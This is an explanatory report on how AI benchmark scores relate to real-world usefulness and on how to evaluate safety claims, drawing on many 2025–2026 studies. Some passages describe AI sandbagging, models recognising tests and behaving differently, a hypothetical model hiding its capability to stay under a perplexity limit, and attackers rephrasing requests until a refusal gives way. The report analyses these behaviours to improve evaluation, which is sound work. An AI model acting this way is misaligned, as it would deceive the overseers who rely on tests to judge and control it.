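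Benchmarks also count every failed task equally, but at work a clumsy error message does almost no harm, while a patch that deletes customer records could ruin the company. Scores can also understate how well a model does in use, because a user can send work back with a comment, which most benchmarks don't allow.

A simple calculation shows how the same success rate can help one person and slow down another. Suppose a job takes *h* minutes by hand, and instructing the model and checking its work takes *v* minutes. The work is usable with probability *p*, and otherwise the person starts again by hand. The average time saved is

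saving = p · h − v

If a model succeeds half the time, and instructing it and checking its work takes 20 minutes, using it shortens a two-hour job by 40 minutes on average but lengthens a half-hour job by five. An expert who could do the two-hour job in half an hour would lose time by using the model. The formula leaves out failed attempts that are still partly useful and unnoticed mistakes, which can cost far more than the job itself.

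### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR published a study that replaced SWE-bench Verified's automated tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. For each patch, they decided whether they would accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automated tests, and METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

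The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, although all 47 had been merged into their projects. Reviewers differ in taste, so counting every rejection against the models would be unfair. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

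After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. These two figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had patches accepted on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

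The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% baseline as exact in its calculation. The baseline is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the average gap between 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones.

Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem, so their faults had slipped past the tests. The balance differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only matters of code quality. METR also converted both kinds of verdict into 50% time horizons:

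| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second by test results but tied for last by maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality much weaker than the Claude models'. The time horizon estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to fit the curve well. METR trusts only the general finding that horizons based on tests are much longer than those based on maintainers' decisions. Acceptance rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when METR included only models that led the field when released.

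METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. One comment might have been enough to fix a patch with poor style, and better prompts might have prevented the problem. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The study covers one harness and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

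The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks even tenfold gaps close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes 10 to 20 months. But test scores would also rise in that time, so they could still overstate how many patches maintainers would accept.

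### Experienced developers with and without AI

Patch reviews show whether the work is acceptable, but not whether a person gets more done with the model's help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

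The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who had used those scores to forecast a speedup would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

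The developers' experience explains part of the result. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, which they could do quickly without AI, and said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also saw early signs that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out tests or documentation.

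METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI now helps.

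The trial probably missed much of the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that might take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, an account by a participant in the first trial, also describes holding back important or daunting tasks. As AI becomes more useful, researchers running such trials find it harder to include the people and tasks that would show the largest gains.

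Larger trials in companies found a benefit even from earlier tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who had access to an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This is compatible with METR's first trial, which studied a few experts on code they knew extremely well. The company trials also counted completed tasks, a number developers can raise by dividing their work into smaller pieces, whereas METR fixed each task before deciding whether to allow AI.

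Users' own reports are unreliable evidence of how well AI performs in use. In a survey from May 2026, workers typically reported being three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value (METR, 2026). METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what users believed and what was measured, gave lower estimates of value than any other group.

### Medical advice to the public

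A model can also give good answers in a test but be little help to the people who consult it. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial of medical advice, *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). In the trial, 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

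| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The models had the medical knowledge, since they did well when researchers gave them the full scenario. But participants often left out important details, and they didn't always recognize the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. Medical exams and conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

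The trial used invented cases, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms more or less carefully. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Exam scores wouldn't show whether they are, because exam questions already contain the details a doctor would have to ask for.

### More code and more software

Even when AI makes individual programmers faster, their customers may not get much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from suggestions while typing to agents that work alone, had these effects:

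| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They model each stage of production as a combination of the previous stage's output, X, and human effort, H. With equal weights, chosen here only for illustration, the formula is

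Y = (½ · X^ρ + ½ · H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the stage's output, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The gain shrinks in this way at every stage that still needs people.

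Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find good ones. The study can't measure software quality directly and largely misses programs that companies build for themselves, so it doesn't show that the additional code was worthless.

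In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied private code from 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Comparing developers' output before and after they adopted AI, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to its use. AI may also have caused part of the remaining rise, but they could not tell because that rise occurred among all developers at once.

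The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which is reassuring about sudden failures but is little evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain in two years. People reviewed 68% of the changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while automated reviewers took over much of the work.

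By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, and the company was still accepting about 85% of all pull requests. METR's maintainers had accepted a far smaller share of AI patches. One likely reason is that the company's developers could correct the AI's work before submitting it. Lighter review at the company probably also raised its acceptance rate.

These studies disagree about whether better models bring larger gains. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on output followed the timing of major model launches. A study by He and colleagues found no additional gain for AI users, compared with coworkers who weren't using AI, after any of three Claude releases that raised benchmark scores. But the comparison group was small, with only 36 non-users left after the last release, and an improvement that helped everyone would not have shown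 up.

### When tests understate usefulness

Benchmarks made of short tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, can also miss large gains, because even a perfect score is little evidence of how well a model handles longer work. Epoch AI examined accepted changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and found that a small but growing share of engineers' days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. But those time estimates came from other AI models, which may have overestimated how long a person would need.

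Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that code grew far more than releases, which is a reason for caution.

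### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, rising test scores came before results that nobody had achieved without AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI struggled with school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems written so that only the best human experts could solve them. *FrontierMath* also announced a set of unsolved problems called Open Problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier versions of these problems but made little progress on the real ones, and sometimes gave up after recognizing that a problem was unsolved.

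GPT-5.4 Pro then solved one of them, a problem that mathematicians had rated moderately interesting. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could solve it too. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own by July 2026, although these still relied on known techniques. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

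The earlier scores correctly indicated the direction of progress, but no one could have predicted the date from them. A famous success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds, since companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. To measure that, someone has to choose the problems in advance and count the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test of 68 important problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models, including two versions of Claude, solved none.

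That score understated what GPT-6 Astra could do. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, it solved three more problems. All the successful attempts at those three cost more than $300 each, so the original limit would have cut them off. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000.

The test also requires models to write their proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, so a model could find a proof and still fail the test. The Claude models scored 0% in September, but by November Claude had contributed to a major proof. Alpöge's work had no fixed $300 limit and involved an expert mathematician.

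Even in mathematics, people may want more than a correct result. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want to understand why. Scores on a benchmark that counts verified proofs can predict whether a model will produce more of them, but not how much people will learn from them.

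### Where scores predict well

Scores predict performance best when the test and the real job have the same standard of success. A Lean proof that passes the checker in a benchmark would also pass it in research. But a patch that passes SWE-bench's tests still needs a maintainer's approval, and a patient still has to receive correct medical advice and recognize it. Each extra step that a test leaves out is another point where a model that scored well can fail in use.

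Whether a benchmark score understates or overstates a model's usefulness depends largely on how easily users can recognize failures. If checking is easy, they can try repeatedly and keep only the successes, so even a model with a low score may be useful. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts cost money, but nobody mistook them for proofs. A patient who can't tell good advice from bad can't discard the failures, so a model that is right 95% of the time in a test may not help at all. Programming falls between the two, because tests catch some faults and people must look for the rest.

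The setting can matter as much as the field. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. The developers in METR's first trial worked on projects about ten years old. A model's coding score is therefore a better predictor of how much it will help a team starting a new program than a team maintaining an old system whose engineers know its rules but mostly haven't written them down.

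## Safety claims and comparisons

A few convincing successes are enough to show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, provided the successes were legitimate. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because it may have failed for other reasons. The prompt may have been poor, the token limit too low or the task unfair, or the model may have held back. A low score shows that the ability is absent only if the elicitation was strong and the model was trying.

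Safety claims therefore reverse the usual burden of proof. Since careless testing can make a model look harmless, a developer who claims that a model is harmless has to show that the testing was thorough. Scoring rules that are cautious for capability claims can also be risky for safety claims. METR's rule of counting cheating runs as failures guarded against overrating GPT-5.6 Sol, but underrating a model is the more dangerous mistake when the question is whether it is too weak to do harm.

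Whether a forecast is conservative depends on how it is used. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicts scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, both for agents with basic tools and prompts and for optimized agents. It calls the basic forecast conservative, which is true for an investor who wants to avoid overestimating capabilities. But someone who needs safeguards in place before a dangerous ability arrives should plan around the optimized forecast.

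### Zero successes in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of *n* independent attempts. If its true chance of success is *p* per attempt, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For *n* = 100, the bound is 2.95%, or roughly 3%. A hundred failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 34 attempts, and another hundred attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

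The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide weaker evidence than one attempt at each of a hundred tasks, because a model that can't do a task will tend to fail it every time. If repeated attempts at a task always have the same result, the hundred attempts provide no more evidence than ten, and the model might still be able to do up to 26% of similar tasks.

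The bound applies only to the kinds of task and the settings that the testers sampled. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. A hundred failed runs at ten million tokens would have given a bound of 3%, which would have been correct for that limit but would not have shown how often a model succeeds with 50 million. More runs at the same limit would only have made the bound more precise. Testers learn more by giving the model better conditions than an attacker is likely to have, such as hints, extra tokens and expert help, and seeing whether it still fails.

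### Unable, unwilling or safer than a rival

Someone who says a model is "safe" may mean that it lacks a dangerous ability, that it refuses harmful requests, or that it is safer than another model, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Before claiming that a model lacks an ability, testers have to remove its refusals. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it if somebody finds a way around the refusal. Testers also need to know what people could do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a threat simulation in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates is the model's contribution. The forum also describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an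 intolerable risk, so that they can't change the criteria after seeing the results.

A claim about refusals concerns the finished product, including its filters and safety training. Refusing a long list of blunt requests is weak evidence for such a claim, because people who want forbidden help will rephrase. If a model refuses 99% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries a hundred different wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore let attackers adapt their requests to the model's responses. They should also check that the model still answers harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score.

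To show that one model is safer than another, testers have to expose both to the same threats with equal effort and account for how much harm each failure could do. Suppose model A helps with 2% of harmful requests and model B with 10%, but A is more capable, so its help raises an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, while B's raises it by one. On average, each request to A adds 0.2 points to the chance of a successful attack, and each request to B adds 0.1. A would rank higher on a refusal leaderboard even though it adds twice as much risk per request. An overall safety ranking also has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as bad medical advice and help with fraud, and testing can't determine those weights. Evidence could support a narrower claim, such as that one model is safer against attempts to get help with fraud.

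### Safety scores that follow general ability

Even on a test of one specific harm, a better score may have little to do with work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this for dozens of benchmarks and models. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score per model. Then they calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. These are some of the results:

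| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
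| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

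One of their examples shows how this can happen through the scoring rule alone. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. In simplified form, it has two parts:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here *c* is the confidence the model states and *a* is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the second model is right more often. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error alone, the correlation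 was 0.20.

A safety property can be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A clinic has good reason to prefer a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. But the correlation weakens the claim that the developer's safety work caused it. To support that claim, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the safety work, or at least compare models with similar general ability. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers can rely on such conventions. They point out that Google DeepMind used as a safety measure a set of questions that the bias test BBQ included only as a comparison. They recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

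The study's models date from the time of Llama 3, and the correlations may have changed since then as training methods changed. For this reason, Ren and colleagues advise measuring them again regularly. Some of the correlations were uncertain even at the time. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.1, so the jailbreak result is compatible with no relationship. The strong correlations are much less likely to be due to chance. Those for sycophancy and hazardous knowledge also count against the assumption that more capable models are safer in every respect.

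### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

WMDP uses questions to test hazardous knowledge. It does not measure whether a model's knowledge would help an untrained person in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. At the time, leading models were already outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

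The trial ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody gave the participants protocols or technical help. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

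| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was far from significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks overstated the models' value to novices, partly because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, much like the participants in the trial of medical advice. The models also often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos teach manual technique better than text.

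The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, though people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial can't separate the models' weaknesses from novices' poor use of them. This makes it much harder to predict what better-trained users could do, but it hardly affects a claim about what novices could do at the time.

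The finding of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that there was no difference. The estimated ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.15, which falls inside that interval. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

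The result is more informative in absolute terms. The counts make it unlikely that the models raised the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points, so the 22-point rise that the team had planned for can be dismissed. Whether the absolute or relative change matters more depends on the threat. A small absolute gain is reassuring if very few people would ever attempt such work, but if thousands might, doubling a small chance of success could still be serious.

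Other analyses suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, including two outside the main sequence, and estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with the models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome would have been if more people had succeeded.

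The result applies to novices who had mid-2025 models, four hours of training in how to use them and eight weeks in a supplied laboratory. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because later models, specialized tools and more practised users could all do better. But the work was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than it would be in practice. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology questions had not yet made novices competent in the laboratory. It can't support the claim that models in December 2026 give no dangerous help, especially when the users are experts.

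### When a model recognizes a test

Testers usually assume that a model behaves during a test as it would elsewhere, but this fails if the model can tell it is being tested. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, oddly convenient evidence of wrongdoing, or problems much tidier than those in real work. A model that recognizes these clues might refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

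A simple model shows how much this could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of the scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those. In the others it misbehaves at a rate *b*, which is also its rate in real use. The testers will observe

observed rate = (1 − q) · b

If the model recognizes 90% of the scenarios and misbehaves only in the rest, 20% of the time, the observed rate is 2%. A hundred scenarios without misbehaviour would put an upper bound of about 3% on the overall rate, but the bound on *b*, the rate in unrecognized scenarios, would be about 30%, because only a tenth of the scenarios go unrecognized. If the model recognized every scenario, even a million without misbehaviour would leave *b* unknown.

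Testers rarely know *q*, because a model that suspects a test may or may not write so in its reasoning. A test can also overstate the danger, since a model that takes a scenario for a game might do things that it would refuse to do to real people. Recognition alone therefore doesn't prove that a test understated the danger, but it does make the result harder to apply to ordinary use.

A model's awareness that it is being tested most directly affects claims about refusals and good behaviour, since a model that demonstrates an ability has it whether or not it knew about the test. Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from records of real use, comparing results on tests that are easier and harder to recognise, and continuing to check behaviour after release. When testing abilities, they can also train the model on similar tasks, which may draw out skills it didn't show when prompted.

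OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" and says that today's main methods of alignment auditing will degrade further. The passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, comes from a proposal to base safety decisions partly on a measure that doesn't involve watching a model's behaviour.

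### Pacing AI by one number

That measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Like the likelihood tests for contamination, it uses the probability *p* that the model gives to each token of a text. The average of −log p over the tokens is the model's *loss*, and perplexity is e^loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

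In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) reported OpenAI's own measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

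Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark score. It doesn't depend on a grader or a harness, and it can keep improving after models have solved every task on an ordinary benchmark. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It is also calculated from the probabilities of a model that has only been through *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, so there is no staged scenario for the model to recognize.

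Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in limiting models by their loss. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which a limit on loss would have treated as equals because their pretraining loss was roughly the same, although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

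A limit might also change what developers do. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit had given everyone a reason to concentrate on other methods.

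Loss per token is hard to compare across laboratories because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,750, their losses per token are 0.71 and 0.57, and a rule that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily supply a shared dataset.

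Cheating is a harder problem, because developers normally want good scores but under a limit would have a reason to make a model look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version with very small probabilities could work. If one token in a thousand got a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the average loss would rise by 0.23, and a model with a loss of 0.60 would appear to have a loss of 0.83. Auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability. Elicitation would be as necessary here as in any other test for the absence of an ability.

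Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki raises in the post. Two are the problems of comparing laboratories and of progress outside pretraining. The others are that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that a perplexity figure isn't tied to any test developers could use to decide what to do. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could accumulate better training methods during a pause and then catch up quickly, or have those methods stolen. They still support the proposal, because they think any delay would be valuable now and a first standard could lead to better ones.

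Their argument is reasonable for a brake, which can be useful without being precise, but it doesn't make perplexity evidence of safety. A developer whose model crosses the limit has reason to stop and investigate, but a model that stays above it could still have become dangerous through reinforcement learning, better tools or a larger inference budget. Pachocki's version allows for this by including other measurements and a monitoring milestone, though the easily measured perplexity limit could become the whole rule. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

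Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three other things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These bear more directly on whether people remain in control, but outsiders can't yet check them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

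## Lessons from the replication crisis

Long before AI developers began publishing their own test scores, researchers in psychology and medicine had a similar problem. They wanted positive results, and they could choose how to analyse their data and what to publish. Both fields have since tried several remedies, and there is evidence about how well they work.

### What went wrong

Researchers can usually analyse the same data in many reasonable ways. They can leave out unusual participants, stop collecting data early or choose among several outcomes. A 2011 paper by Simmons and colleagues, cited in Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), showed that undisclosed flexibility of this kind can greatly increase the rate of false findings. If a treatment does nothing and a researcher tests its effect on ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at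 least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Trying analyses until one gives a significant result is called *p-hacking*. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell. The laboratory reported that larger plates made people overeat and that cartoon stickers made children eat more apples. Investigators found that it had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something significant appeared, and journals retracted 18 of its papers.

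The second problem was publication bias. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites an estimate that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published but only 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if a drug worked in 50 of 100 trials, readers would see 49 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and the drug would seem to work in two-thirds of its trials.

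In 2015, a group of researchers called the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were about half as large on average. A repeat can fail because of chance or a difference in the participants, so a failure doesn't prove that the original finding was false. But we would expect smaller effects in the repeats if researchers and journals had selected the most striking results, much as a developer might publish the best of ten scores.

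### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study record the hypothesis, test and analysis publicly before seeing the results. They can still try other analyses, but readers can tell which one they planned.

Heart medicine provides striking evidence for preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and two (8%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Twelve of the 25 found significant benefits on other cardiovascular measures, so if the researchers had been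 free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been about the same as before 2000.

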